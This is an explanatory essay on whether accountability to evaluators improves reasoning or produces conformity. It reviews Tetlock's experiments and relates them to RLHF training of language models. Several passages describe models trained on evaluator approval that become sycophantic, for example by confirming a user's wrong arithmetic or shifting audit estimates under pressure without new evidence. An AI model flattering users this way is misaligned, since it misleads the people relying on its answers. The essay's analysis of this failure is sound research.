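# Does Training Under Evaluator Accountability Produce Better Reasoning or Audience-Pleasing Conformity?

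## What accountability means for people and for language models

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments or actions to others. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) traces research on it to studies of negotiation in the early 1970s. Researchers have since studied auditors, managers, forecasters and soldiers. Much of this research concerns whether people who know they will have to explain themselves reason better or say what the listener wants to hear. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them on the judgments of evaluators.

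Suppose two intelligence analysts have the same evidence on whether a foreign government is building nuclear weapons, and both expect questions when they brief their superiors. The first analyst's superior has argued for months that it is. The second's has never voiced an opinion on the matter. The first analyst can guess which conclusion will be welcome and easily adopt it. The second has no such guide, and might prepare for every likely objection or give a vague answer somewhere in the middle. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish two possible effects of such an audience, changing what analysts say they think and changing how they actually think.

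Every day, chatbots respond to both kinds of superior: users who reveal their own view and users who don't. For example, one user pastes in a proof, says it is surely correct and asks for a check, while another pastes in the same proof and asks only whether it is correct.

### Who answers to whom, and for what

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the accountability experiments in 1999, and later researchers still use their definition of accountability. *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* states it as an implicit or explicit expectation that one may have to justify one's actions to others. In *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022) use a broader wording that also covers beliefs and feelings.

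According to Hall and colleagues, people are accountable when they think that they may be evaluated, that they might have to explain themselves, and that some reward or penalty depends on the evaluation. The audience must also matter to them, but the evaluation need never take place. On this view accountability is a state of mind, so an official who doesn't know that an inspector will open his files next week is not yet accountable in the psychological sense. Researchers can create this state in a laboratory with a few sentences of instruction, and can easily check for it. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* asked participants, on a seven-point scale, whether they expected to explain their reasons to an experimenter.

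Tetlock and Mellers treat accountability as a set of variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Experiments change one of these variables at a time.

Accountability depends partly on who the evaluator is. An analyst may answer to an equal or a superior, who may be friendly or hostile and may tolerate dissent or punish it.

Accountability also varies in what the person knows of the evaluator's opinions. An audience is known if the person knows its views on the question before answering, and unknown otherwise. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, created both conditions with short instructions. Their subjects gave opinions on four public issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers told one group that its answers were confidential and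 untraceable, and that researchers at a different institution would analyse them. They told the other groups that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another subject, on tape. Some of these subjects learned nothing about their partner, while others learned that the partner held consistently liberal views or consistently conservative ones. The design let the researchers look for a strategic attitude shift (moving one's stated position towards the audience's), pre-emptive self-criticism (anticipating objections before taking a position) and defensive bolstering (piling up reasons for a position already taken).

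Timing matters because people who learn of an evaluation before deciding can still change course, while those who learn of it afterwards can only defend or disown their decision. The 1989 experiment varied a related factor, whether subjects had committed themselves to a position before they wrote down their thoughts. All the accountable subjects knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but some wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a rating scale and others did so afterwards.

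Accountability also varies in what is evaluated. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) defines process accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's efforts and strategies, and outcome accountability as the expectation of having to answer only for the result. A 2007 American intelligence directive, reproduced by Tetlock and Mellers, focuses mostly on process. It calls on analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, state their uncertainty and keep evidence separate from assumption. Accuracy is last on the list, with the caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish.

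Process accountability ranges from strict to loose. At the strict end, Chang and colleagues write, an organisation prescribes each step of the job, as on an assembly line. Most laboratory experiments are at the loose end, where subjects learn only that researchers will read their reasons and grade the quality of those reasons. These subjects also know as little as possible about what the researchers think. Because laboratory experiments tend to combine loose process accountability with an audience whose views are unknown, an experimenter may credit one with a benefit that came from the other.

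### How developers train a model on evaluators' judgments

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It can then give many different answers to the same prompt, some more probable than others. Developers train it further to favour the answers people want, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the standard form of this method.

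An evaluator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The gap between two scores is meant to predict how often evaluators will prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, equal scores predict an even split, a one-point lead predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a two-point lead predicts about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps it from changing too much.

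In that last step, the reward model takes the place of the human evaluators. It is trained only on their choices. An evaluator may have picked an answer because it was correct, because it was clear, or because it took the user's side, and the data don't show which.

The most obvious risk of this arrangement is sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. A model may confirm a mistaken calculation, accept a flawed premise or echo a political opinion. The stance may be only implied, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about climate change. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and neither is getting a question wrong when the user has expressed no view, which is an error of competence. Some researchers also apply the term to flattery and uncritical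 emotional support, which may involve no factual error, so rates of sycophancy from different studies do not always refer to the same behaviour.

Developers also choose which part of an answer to reward. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, while process supervision rewards the intermediate steps as well or instead. If a model solves an equation but makes two errors that cancel out, it gets full marks under outcome supervision and loses marks for the faulty steps under process supervision. This distinction resembles the one between outcome and process accountability in what the evaluator looks at, but that doesn't establish whether people and models react alike.

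What to reward is a separate choice from where the reward comes from. The reward can come from a person's preferences or from a program that runs software tests or checks a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a checker that rewards wrong answers, which has a specification error, from a reward model that favours agreement, which may be accurately reproducing its evaluators' preferences.

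### A named audience and a trained habit

A prompt can introduce an evaluator without changing the model itself. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gives a model the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. The model reads a client's figures and then makes an estimate, such as how much the client should set aside for customers who will not pay. In one case the client has recorded 850 thousand dollars and the audit team expects 1,900 to 2,000 thousand. After the model gives its own figure, the partner in charge, a colleague, a reviewer at another firm or the client's finance chief tells it in a message that the figure is too high or too low. The message contains no new evidence about the account.

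Training a model to score highly alters the numerical weights that produce its answers, and the effect carries over into every later conversation, including those with no evaluator. Answers that scored well become more probable whether or not the model represents a scorer or expects to be judged. Hall and colleagues treat accountability as a state of mind, so training alone would not meet their criterion. The term "trained accountability" therefore stretches the concept to cover a process that may work without the expectation that defines accountability in people.

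The human experiments resemble prompting much more than training. A subject reads an instruction, answers, and leaves. Chang and colleagues point out that most of the earlier research took place in single sessions, with little or no opportunity to learn from the results. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, about "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's position and return to their own once the audience has gone. A model's reaction to a named audience can disappear in the same way, since a new conversation starts without that audience. A habit acquired in training, however, stays until further training removes it. The nearest human counterpart to training is a long run of judgments with consequences, such as a career in which agreeable reports bring promotion. Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament also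 comes closer than a single session, because it lasted ten months and offered participants up to 137 questions.

Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of accountability. People come to the laboratory with decades of practice in getting along with others, and Tetlock and colleagues started from the idea that shifting towards an audience might be so well learned that it is almost automatic. A model's response to a partner's objection may likewise depend on what evaluators rewarded during its training.

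The stakes differ too. A subject who must defend an opinion on tape risks embarrassment. Wang argues that a model has nothing to gain or lose, so a challenge can influence it only as information about the case, never through a wish for approval. This may not follow, because training on people's approval could give a model a habit of yielding to challenges regardless of the information in them, even if it has no wish for approval.

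### Complexity, accuracy and approval

Claims that accountability improves reasoning rest on several different measurements. Tetlock and colleagues scored their subjects' written thoughts for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how many distinct considerations a writer recognises and how far the writer connects them. A text that only calls capital punishment barbaric gets a 1. A text that mentions both disgust at terrible crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person, without relating the two, gets a 3. A writer might reach a 5 by explaining why victims and criminals see the matter differently and then working out when the penalty would be acceptable.

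Scorers rate an argument's structure and ignore its position, so a supporter and an opponent of capital punishment can get the same score. A high score does not guarantee a correct conclusion, and on this question there is no answer key to check conclusions against.

Judging accuracy requires something to check an answer against. Chang and colleagues asked forecasters whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in a European Union country before 1 June 2015, a question that events would settle. Other judgments are harder to score. Tetlock and Mellers mention an expert who in 1988 expected the Soviet Union to fall apart within ten years but not within five. The expert got the timing wrong but was still much closer to the truth than the consensus at the time. Error counts can also mislead, because two analysts who are equally good at telling weapons programmes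 from harmless ones may make different mistakes if one raises the alarm on less evidence than the other. Wang's audit cases have no correct figure, so Wang reports how far the estimates move and makes no claim about whether they improve.

Approval is how much the evaluator likes the answer. Adam Smith, whom Hall and colleagues quote, thought that an accountable being must regulate its actions by the "good-liking" of whoever it answers to. Tetlock and Mellers consider approval, which they call customer satisfaction, as a possible goal for intelligence agencies, and warn that it may lead analysts to reinforce a politician's mistaken beliefs about the world. In RLHF, the reward model's score predicts approval.

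The same answer can rate differently on accuracy, complexity and approval. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that 17 times 24 is 398 and ask whether that looks right. "No, it is 408" is accurate but has almost no complexity, and it may irritate the user. A longer reply could discuss rounding, mental arithmetic and the uses of a rough estimate before concluding that 398 is a reasonable answer. A scorer might find several perspectives in that reply and the user might like it better, but it would still be wrong. RLHF trains models directly on evaluators' approval, so it makes a model more accurate only to the extent that evaluators notice errors and prefer answers without them.

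## How people respond to an audience whose views they know or do not know

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, some subjects expected to justify their opinions to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they did not know. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's 1985 chapter, reports that subjects who knew the other person's views moved their stated positions towards them, while the complexity of their thinking did not change. Subjects who did not know those views kept their positions but thought about the issues in more complex ways. They appeared to be looking for objections a critic might raise.

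All these people expected to justify themselves, so that expectation alone cannot explain why they behaved differently. Those who knew the listener's opinion could easily avoid an argument by agreeing, but not all of them did. According to Tetlock and colleagues, subjects who refused to shift their views towards those of a known audience thought about the issues in more complex ways than subjects who shifted. Someone who intends to disagree with a listener has to prepare for objections, much like someone who doesn't know what the listener thinks.

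### The social contingency model

Earlier studies of accountability had seemed to contradict each other. Negotiators who had to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look tough. In several judgment tasks, however, accountable people paid closer attention to evidence against their first impressions. In 1979, Fox and Staw found that among decision-makers responsible for a failing policy, those with insecure jobs and a sceptical board were the most likely to commit more resources to it.

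In 1985 Tetlock proposed the social contingency model, in which each of these responses belongs to a different situation. He assumed that people everywhere have to answer for their conduct and that they want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to, a view he summed up as the person as politician. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can.

Suppose a teacher's school is considering a ban on phones. If she has not yet taken a position and knows that the head teacher wants the ban, the easiest response is to support it. Tetlock called this rule of thumb the acceptability heuristic, and it leads to a strategic attitude shift. If the head has given no hint, she has no safe answer to adopt, so she has to consider what the head might object to in either position, which is called pre-emptive self-criticism. If she has already told her colleagues that she opposes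 the ban, changing her mind could make her look weak, so she turns to defensive bolstering, spending most of her effort on finding reasons why she was right.

People can also mix these strategies. When the teacher doesn't know the head's view, she might guess it and lean towards it while still preparing for objections. When she does know it, she might think through the head's arguments and come to accept them. This mixing makes the model hard to test on any one person, but it still makes definite predictions about how groups in the three situations will differ on average.

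### The 1989 experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested these predictions in the experiment described earlier, randomly assigning 325 subjects to eight groups of about 40. For each type of audience (none, unknown, liberal or conservative), one group wrote down its thoughts before stating its attitudes and another wrote them down afterwards. The issues were capital punishment, the nuclear freeze, quotas for minority groups in university admissions and hiring, and tuition at the University of California. Subjects in the liberal condition learned that their future discussion partner supported quotas and the freeze and opposed tuition and the death penalty. The conservative partner took the opposite side on every issue.

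Subjects had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about each issue. They put a code number on these notes instead of a name, and the researchers promised that nobody could trace the notes to them. They then rated each policy on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. Accountable subjects knew that their partner would see these ratings and that the conversation would be about the ratings. The researchers could therefore compare what subjects wrote in confidence with what they were prepared to show someone else.

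Two scorers rated the notes for integrative complexity. On tuition, a student who wrote only that education is a right would score 1. A student who wrote that tuition would keep some poor students out but that the university needs money for teaching would score 3. To score 5, the student would also have to explain how those two points relate. No subject in the study scored a 7.

The researchers also measured how one-sided the notes were. They divided the number of liberal or conservative thoughts, whichever was larger, by the total number of thoughts, including neutral ones. A subject with three liberal thoughts, one conservative thought and one neutral thought would score 0.6, and a subject with only liberal thoughts would score 1. More complex notes were usually less one-sided (correlation −0.80).

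The averages for the eight groups were as follows. Higher attitude scores are more liberal, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Order | Audience | Complexity | One-sidedness | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Stated attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 5.49 |
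| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 4.37 |
| Attitudes first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 4.64 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 4.71 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 4.67 |

Among subjects who wrote their thoughts first, the unknown audience raised complexity as predicted, with an average score of 2.05 against 1.56 for subjects who answered to nobody. Scores varied little from person to person, so this gap is statistically large, at roughly 0.9 of a standard deviation when calculated from the reported test. Even so, the average subject in the best group had only begun to acknowledge a second side, since a score of 2 is halfway between a one-sided text and one that recognises two considerations. The effect was clear on three of the issues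 and weaker on tuition.

Subjects who knew their audience's views scored 1.66 with a liberal partner and 1.76 with a conservative one. Neither score was reliably higher than the unaccountable group's, and both were clearly lower than the 2.05 of subjects with an unknown partner. Subjects who knew their partner's views changed their stated attitudes instead. Against a baseline of 4.80, the average attitude score was 5.49 with a liberal partner and 4.37 with a conservative one. With an unknown partner it was 4.68, which gives little sign of a shift in either political direction.

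Among subjects who had already stated their attitudes, accountability lowered the complexity of their notes from 1.64 with no audience to 1.39 with an unknown audience and 1.32 with a liberal one. The drop to 1.47 with a conservative audience was smaller and only just statistically significant. People writing for an unknown audience therefore produced the most complex notes when they were still undecided, but simpler notes than people with no audience once they had committed themselves.

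Unaccountable subjects' thinking was about equally complex whether they stated their attitudes before or after listing their thoughts. Tetlock and his colleagues had expected commitment to simplify thinking even without an audience, because people like to feel consistent. Commitment did affect which thoughts the subjects listed. Most were liberal, and the unaccountable ones listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts after stating their attitudes, compared with 1.75 before. Commitment therefore seems to have led even unaccountable subjects to gather support for their position, but it simplified thinking only among those who expected to defend their views. Those subjects may have wanted a tidy case for the discussion, or expecting the discussion may have made them more uncomfortable with their own doubts, and the results fit both explanations.

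Accountable subjects felt more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), although they also had more fun. But general self-consciousness about being recorded can't explain why complexity rose in one accountable group and fell in another, because every accountable subject expected a recorded conversation, whoever the partner was and whichever task came first.

### Conformity that takes thought

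Subjects moved towards their audience's views only if they had first spent several minutes writing about the issues. Those who rated the policies straight away hardly shifted, averaging 4.71 for a liberal partner and 4.67 for a conservative one. This went against the main prediction of Tetlock and his colleagues, who expected people to agree with an audience by reflex. If they did, they should agree whether or not they have had time to think.

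The researchers had described another way this could happen. A person preparing for a conversation tries to imagine how the other person thinks. Arguments for the other person's side then come to mind more easily, and people judge their own position partly by the arguments they can think of. The subjects' notes fit this account. Those who expected to talk with a liberal wrote more liberal thoughts and fewer conservative ones than the unaccountable group, and those who expected a conservative did the reverse. When the researchers adjusted for the number of thoughts on each side, the shifts in attitude became much smaller but did not disappear.

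Tetlock and his colleagues concluded that the shifts came largely from an honest effort to understand the partner's perspective. A less charitable reading is that subjects decided early to agree with the partner and spent the writing time collecting arguments for that position. In either case, their notes would lean towards the partner's view and their attitudes would match their notes. The statistical adjustment cannot distinguish the two explanations because it shows only that thoughts and attitudes moved together. The delay itself may also have contributed to the shifts, since no group waited for the same length of time without writing.

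A person can reason carefully and still conform to an audience's views. Social psychologists commonly distinguish heuristic processing, which relies on quick rules of thumb, from systematic processing, which is slower and more thorough. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) treat effort and bias as separate matters. Either kind of processing can be fairly open-minded when a person wants to be accurate, or biased when they want to defend a position or make a good impression.

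Chen and colleagues (1996), in *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along*, tested this more directly by giving some participants the goal of having a pleasant conversation and others the goal of forming an accurate opinion. All of them expected to discuss an issue with a partner who was either for or against it. Participants who wanted a pleasant conversation were particularly likely to express attitudes that matched their partner's. In the second of two studies, wanting to get along also biased their more effortful thinking, which led them to the partner's position. Participants who wanted accuracy considered the issue fairly evenly, and the partner's opinion did not sway them.

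The 1989 subjects had no such instructions and faced a taped conversation with a stranger, so many of them may have mainly wanted it to go smoothly. If so, a known audience produces conformity mainly when people care more about getting along than about being right. An experiment on business decisions is consistent with this. Participants learned that a member of their group favoured a solution that was in fact poor. Most groups of participants moved towards it, but those who had been primed to think about accuracy and had to explain their decision to that person stayed independent.

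These findings also make it harder to treat complexity as a sign of independent thought. In the 1989 experiment, subjects who expected a conservative partner wrote notes that were just as mixed as those of subjects with an unknown partner (0.74 and 0.75), yet their attitudes moved towards the partner's. A liberal who tries to see things as a conservative does will add conservative thoughts to liberal ones, so the notes will look balanced even if the purpose is to agree. The two groups differed more clearly in their complexity scores (1.76 and 2.05), but only by about 0.3 of a point. To detect conformity, researchers have to compare answers given to audiences with opposite views, as this experiment did, because a single balanced text could come from either independent thought or an effort to agree.

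### Whether the change is private or only public

People who shift towards an audience's views may have changed their minds or may only be saying something convenient. The 1989 results suggest both. Subjects' confidential notes shifted towards the audience's views, which is hard to explain if subjects were only adjusting the ratings their partner would see. But the ratings shifted more than the notes could account for, and adjustment for the partner's benefit could explain the rest. Counting thoughts is a crude measure of belief, however. Five minutes of notes will miss some of a person's reasons, and subjects may have used the notes to rehearse for the conversation.

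A better test would be to tell subjects that the conversation had been cancelled and then ask for their ratings again. People who had been persuaded by the partner's view should keep at least part of their new position, while those who had only been preparing to agree should drop it. The 1989 subjects gave their ratings once, while they still expected to meet their partner.

In his interview with Beck, Tetlock said that some people deliberately make the elastic-band shifts mentioned earlier, while others drift towards what they take to be the prevailing view without noticing. People in the second group would sincerely deny having conformed, so researchers can't establish whether people conformed by asking them about their motives.

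In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) compared the attitudes that American college students reported in private and in public on sensitive social and political topics, and found that concern for their image made the two differ. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a Bocconi University summary of that research, the public statements conveyed 30 to 50 per cent less information about what students thought than the private ones. One would expect such a gap if many students adjusted what they said but kept their own opinions.

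Other experiments have found attitude changes that last after people leave the audience. Researchers asked people for their attitudes in private, then aloud in a group of trained confederates, and then in private again. Participants moved towards the group when they spoke in front of it, especially if it was unanimous, and their later private answers remained closer to the group's. In a follow-up experiment, some of the change remained weeks later, though it was smaller among people who took longer to answer the final questionnaire. Participants in these experiments had heard several people state their views, whereas the 1989 subjects had only read a short description of one partner. That may be why the change lasted, so these results do not show that a shift towards an expected audience would last as long.

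The complexity people add when they don't know their audience's views could also be for show. A cautious speaker can add "however" and "although" to almost any statement. Tetlock told Beck about one of his earliest studies, which looked at whether presidents' statements change in complexity as soon as they take office, before they have had time to learn much about the job. A change that sudden would more likely come from a new audience than from new knowledge.

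Two pieces of evidence suggest that more than style is involved. The subjects in 1989 wrote their complex notes under a promise of confidentiality, so they had little reason to show off. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) tested whether accountable people simply avoid strong claims. It asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades or to judge how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. If accountable subjects were only avoiding strong claims, they would have made milder predictions whatever the evidence. Instead, they responded more strongly than others to additional relevant evidence, though irrelevant details also influenced them.

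### How far the results carry

The 1989 subjects listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative ones, and this affects several results. Subjects shifted 0.69 of a point towards a liberal partner but 0.43 towards a conservative one. The researchers suspect that the political mood among the subjects made them reluctant to move to the right. Subjects who took conservative positions before a liberal partner wrote more complex notes than those who agreed with the partner, as in 1983, but liberals who held out against a conservative showed no such difference. The researchers attribute this to the setting and not to any difference in how liberals and conservatives think. People in a local minority may be more used to defending themselves.

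The mostly liberal setting also meant that subjects who were not told their partner's views could have guessed that the partner, another subject, would probably be liberal. If they had acted on that guess, their attitudes should have shifted in a liberal direction, but on average they were slightly less liberal than the group with no audience. In this experiment, at least, a partner's likely views did not have the same effect as views that subjects had been told.

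The researchers also expected socially anxious people to conform most, since they worry about how others see them, but anxiety was almost unrelated to conformity. Anxious subjects did write more complex notes for an unknown audience, and simpler ones when they had committed themselves and faced a conservative. Dogmatic subjects wrote somewhat simpler notes overall, but accountability affected them much as it affected everyone else. Most of these predictions failed, and with so many comparisons the few successes could be due to chance.

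The four policy questions have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether subjects with an unknown audience reached better conclusions, or whether those who moved towards their partner's view reached worse ones. For example, a student who adopts a well-informed partner's view of nuclear weapons may well hold a better view than before.

Much of the support for the model comes from Tetlock's own laboratory. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, gave subjects real people's answers to 16 items of a personality questionnaire. Subjects formed more complex impressions only if they knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their views. This supports the claim about timing with a different task, but the study used the same complexity score.

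No independent laboratory appears to have published a direct replication of the 1989 experiment. The closest studies, by Chen and colleagues, confirm that people move towards a partner whose opinion they know, and that effortful thinking can be part of how they do it. But the partner's opinion was always known, so these studies provide no independent support for the other half of the model, which predicts that people think in more complex ways when they face an audience whose views they don't know.

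Evidence from working professionals is also limited. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting about advertising copy, with account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies as subjects. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the group they felt answerable to. Their behaviour differed considerably from what laboratory studies had found, but it fits the model's prediction for people who know what their audience wants to hear. Colleagues in an agency, as in most workplaces, have usually had years to learn what the others want to hear.

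Tetlock describes the conditions for self-critical thought as narrow. He told Beck that people must learn of the evaluation before they decide, must not know the audience's views, must respect the audience and must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. People who regard an audience as illegitimate may assert their own views more forcefully or stop engaging with the task. Outside the laboratory, people usually answer to several audiences at once and can try to find out what each one thinks. Politicians, for example, spend a good deal of time with pollsters to learn their audiences' views.

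## When the extra thought improves judgment and when it makes it worse

Nobody can score policy opinions for accuracy, so other experimenters chose tasks with a known error, such as giving too much weight to the first evidence heard. Accountable people made such errors less often on some tasks and more often on others.

### Conditions that favour careful thought

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments and concludes that accountability is most likely to make people think hard and critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know. It is also most likely to do so when the evaluator cares about accuracy, is more interested in how people reason than in any particular result, knows something about the subject and has a legitimate reason for asking.

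Suppose a loan officer must explain to a reviewer why she approved or rejected a business loan. As in the attitude experiments, she is more likely to examine the case critically if she doesn't know whether the reviewer likes to lend. Timing also matters because she interprets the application as she reads it. If she hears about the review only afterwards, she has already formed an impression and may have forgotten details that didn't fit it.

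Someone assessing a firm can infer from her reviewer's interests what kind of answer will satisfy. If the reviewer mainly wants good relations with local firms, a friendly answer will do better than a correct one. If the reviewer will ask how she weighed the firm's debts against its sales, she has a reason to weigh them carefully. But she must also believe that the reviewer could spot a weak argument, because otherwise a fluent explanation is enough, and she must accept that the reviewer has a right to ask. People who feel that a reviewer is prying or trying to control them may put their effort into resisting.

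Lerner and Tetlock drew this list from many experiments, most of which varied only one or two of the conditions. The list therefore doesn't show how much each condition contributes, or whether accountability still helps when one is missing.

### Errors that accountability reduced

People who receive evidence piece by piece often let the first pieces dominate their judgment, which psychologists call the primacy effect. In 1983, Tetlock tested whether accountability would weaken it. As Schillemans (2022) describes in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, 72 students acted as jurors in the murder trial of a Mr Grey. They all read the same evidence for and against him, but in different orders, which should not have changed a fair juror's verdict.

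Students who did not expect to justify themselves gave the early evidence too much weight, a primacy effect. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves showed no such effect and remembered more of the evidence. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment* that the warning worked only if it came before the students began to evaluate the evidence. This suggests that accountability changed how they read, since a later warning should have worked as well if accountability had only made them more careful about what they said.

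In 1985 Tetlock studied another common error, explaining what people do by their character or beliefs when their circumstances explain it better. His subjects read an essay for or against affirmative action. Some were told that the writer had chosen the side, and others that it had been assigned. An assigned essay reveals little about the writer's opinion, but people usually assume the writer believes it anyway. Subjects who didn't have to justify their impressions to anyone made this mistake, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to. Subjects who were told before reading took much more account of whether the side had been assigned.

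Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment also measured confidence. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of a hundred predictions, about eighty should come true. If only sixty do, she is overconfident. Subjects who had read some of a person's questionnaire answers also predicted the rest and rated their confidence. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability made the predictions more accurate and brought confidence closer to accuracy. Differences in the complexity of subjects' impressions statistically explained both improvements. Because the predictions could be checked against the person's actual answers, this is firmer evidence for the value of complex thought than the attitude experiments.

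In all three experiments, subjects could have avoided the error by using information they already had: the later evidence, the fact that the essay was assigned, or answers that didn't fit their first impression of a person. Paying more attention to that information would have been enough, without any special training.

### How irrelevant details weaken a sound prediction

Tetlock and Boettger expected the same effort to make judgment worse when some of the information was useless. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details make people less willing to draw a conclusion that the relevant evidence supports.

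Subjects read about Robert, a student at Berkeley, and predicted his grade point average. They knew that the Berkeley average was about 3.0 and that they should guess that figure if they found nothing useful in the description. Half expected a taped interview afterwards about the information people use to form impressions. The other half were promised that not even the experimenter would know how they had answered.

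The reasoning can go wrong as follows:

1. Robert studies 31 hours a week. On this fact alone, both groups predicted an average of about 3.6.
2. Other subjects also learn that Robert's friends think him honest, that he plays tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he calls himself cheerful and that he has never dated anyone for longer than two months.
3. If none of this has anything to do with grades, hard-working students who play tennis will on average do as well as hard-working students who don't. The best prediction is still about 3.6.
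4. Subjects without an interview ahead of them lowered their predictions to about 3.3, and those expecting one went down to about 3.1.

Suppose Robert's study hours put the odds that he gets high grades at four to one. A detail that is equally common among good and poor students multiplies those odds by one, so they stay at four to one. Someone who averages the four and the one instead of multiplying them gets odds of 2.5 to one, and additional useless details would lower the result further.

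The researchers checked that the details were irrelevant. At least 80 per cent of a separate group of students had to rate each one as useless for predicting grades. Another group judged the details together, in case they meant something in combination, and a third group confirmed that they did not suggest an average student.

In the other version of Robert's story, he studied only 3 hours a week, and irrelevant details pulled predictions up towards 3.0 by about the same amount. The researchers therefore combined the two versions and measured how far predictions were from the average. They did the same for a second task. The same students read about a therapy patient called David and judged how likely he was to be a child abuser, on an 11-point scale with 6 as the neutral answer. The table gives the average distance from the neutral answer.

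| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse, not accountable | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant details added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Contrary evidence added | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Supporting evidence added | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

On both tasks, irrelevant details reduced the accountable subjects' original prediction by more than 80 per cent, but the unaccountable subjects' by less than half. Accountable subjects also treated irrelevant details almost like real contrary evidence. Unaccountable subjects distinguished the two quite well when judging David, averaging 1.45 with irrelevant details and 0.15 with contrary evidence. Accountable subjects averaged 0.45 and 0.25. Accountability led subjects to use more of the information but did not make them better at recognising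 which parts mattered.

Their written thoughts help explain why. One student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought that a student who played sports must have plenty of energy, which would help. When the description contained irrelevant details, accountable subjects wrote more complex impressions of Robert than the others did (2.10 against 1.50 on the 7-point scale). When it contained only his study hours, they had little to interpret, and complexity hardly differed (1.35 against 1.40).

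When irrelevant details were present, students who formed more complex impressions tended to make milder predictions (a correlation of −0.46 on both tasks). Adjusting for complexity weakened the link between accountability and mild predictions but didn't remove it, so complex thinking is probably only part of the explanation. Each average in the table comes from only 20 students, and because the same students did both tasks, the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

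Tetlock and Boettger raise a more basic objection themselves. In ordinary conversation, people don't bring up facts that have nothing to do with the subject. If a researcher says that Robert plays tennis, a listener may reasonably assume that it matters, especially if the listener will soon discuss the case with researchers. On this view, the students were reasoning sensibly about the experimenter, even though they made a worse prediction about Robert. The instructions did warn them that the information might not be useful, but they may have followed their conversational habits anyway. The researchers expected the effect to disappear with details so far-fetched that nobody could connect them to grades, such as methane storms on Jupiter.

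The two explanations lead to different expectations outside the laboratory. A manager reading a file that colleagues put together with care can usually assume that its contents matter. The manager can't assume this when searching through everything a company has stored about an employee, and trying to use all of it could do real damage.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Accountable people can also go wrong by choosing the option they have the best argument for. *The Limits of Attraction* gives the example of two televisions, one rated 7.3 for picture quality at 390 dollars and one rated 8.8 at 610 dollars. Either is a reasonable choice. If the shop adds a third, rated 7.0 at 420 dollars, nobody should want it, because it has a worse picture than the first and costs more. But adding such an option makes people more likely to choose the one that clearly beats it, here the 390-dollar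 set. This is called the attraction effect or the decoy effect.

The decoy gives the buyer no new information about the other two televisions, but it does give him an argument for the cheap set, which is better than the decoy in every way. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that such arguments are especially attractive to people who expect others to judge their choice. A buyer may not know whether his wife agrees that price matters more than picture quality, but whatever her tastes, she can't dispute that the cheap set has a better picture and a lower price than the decoy.

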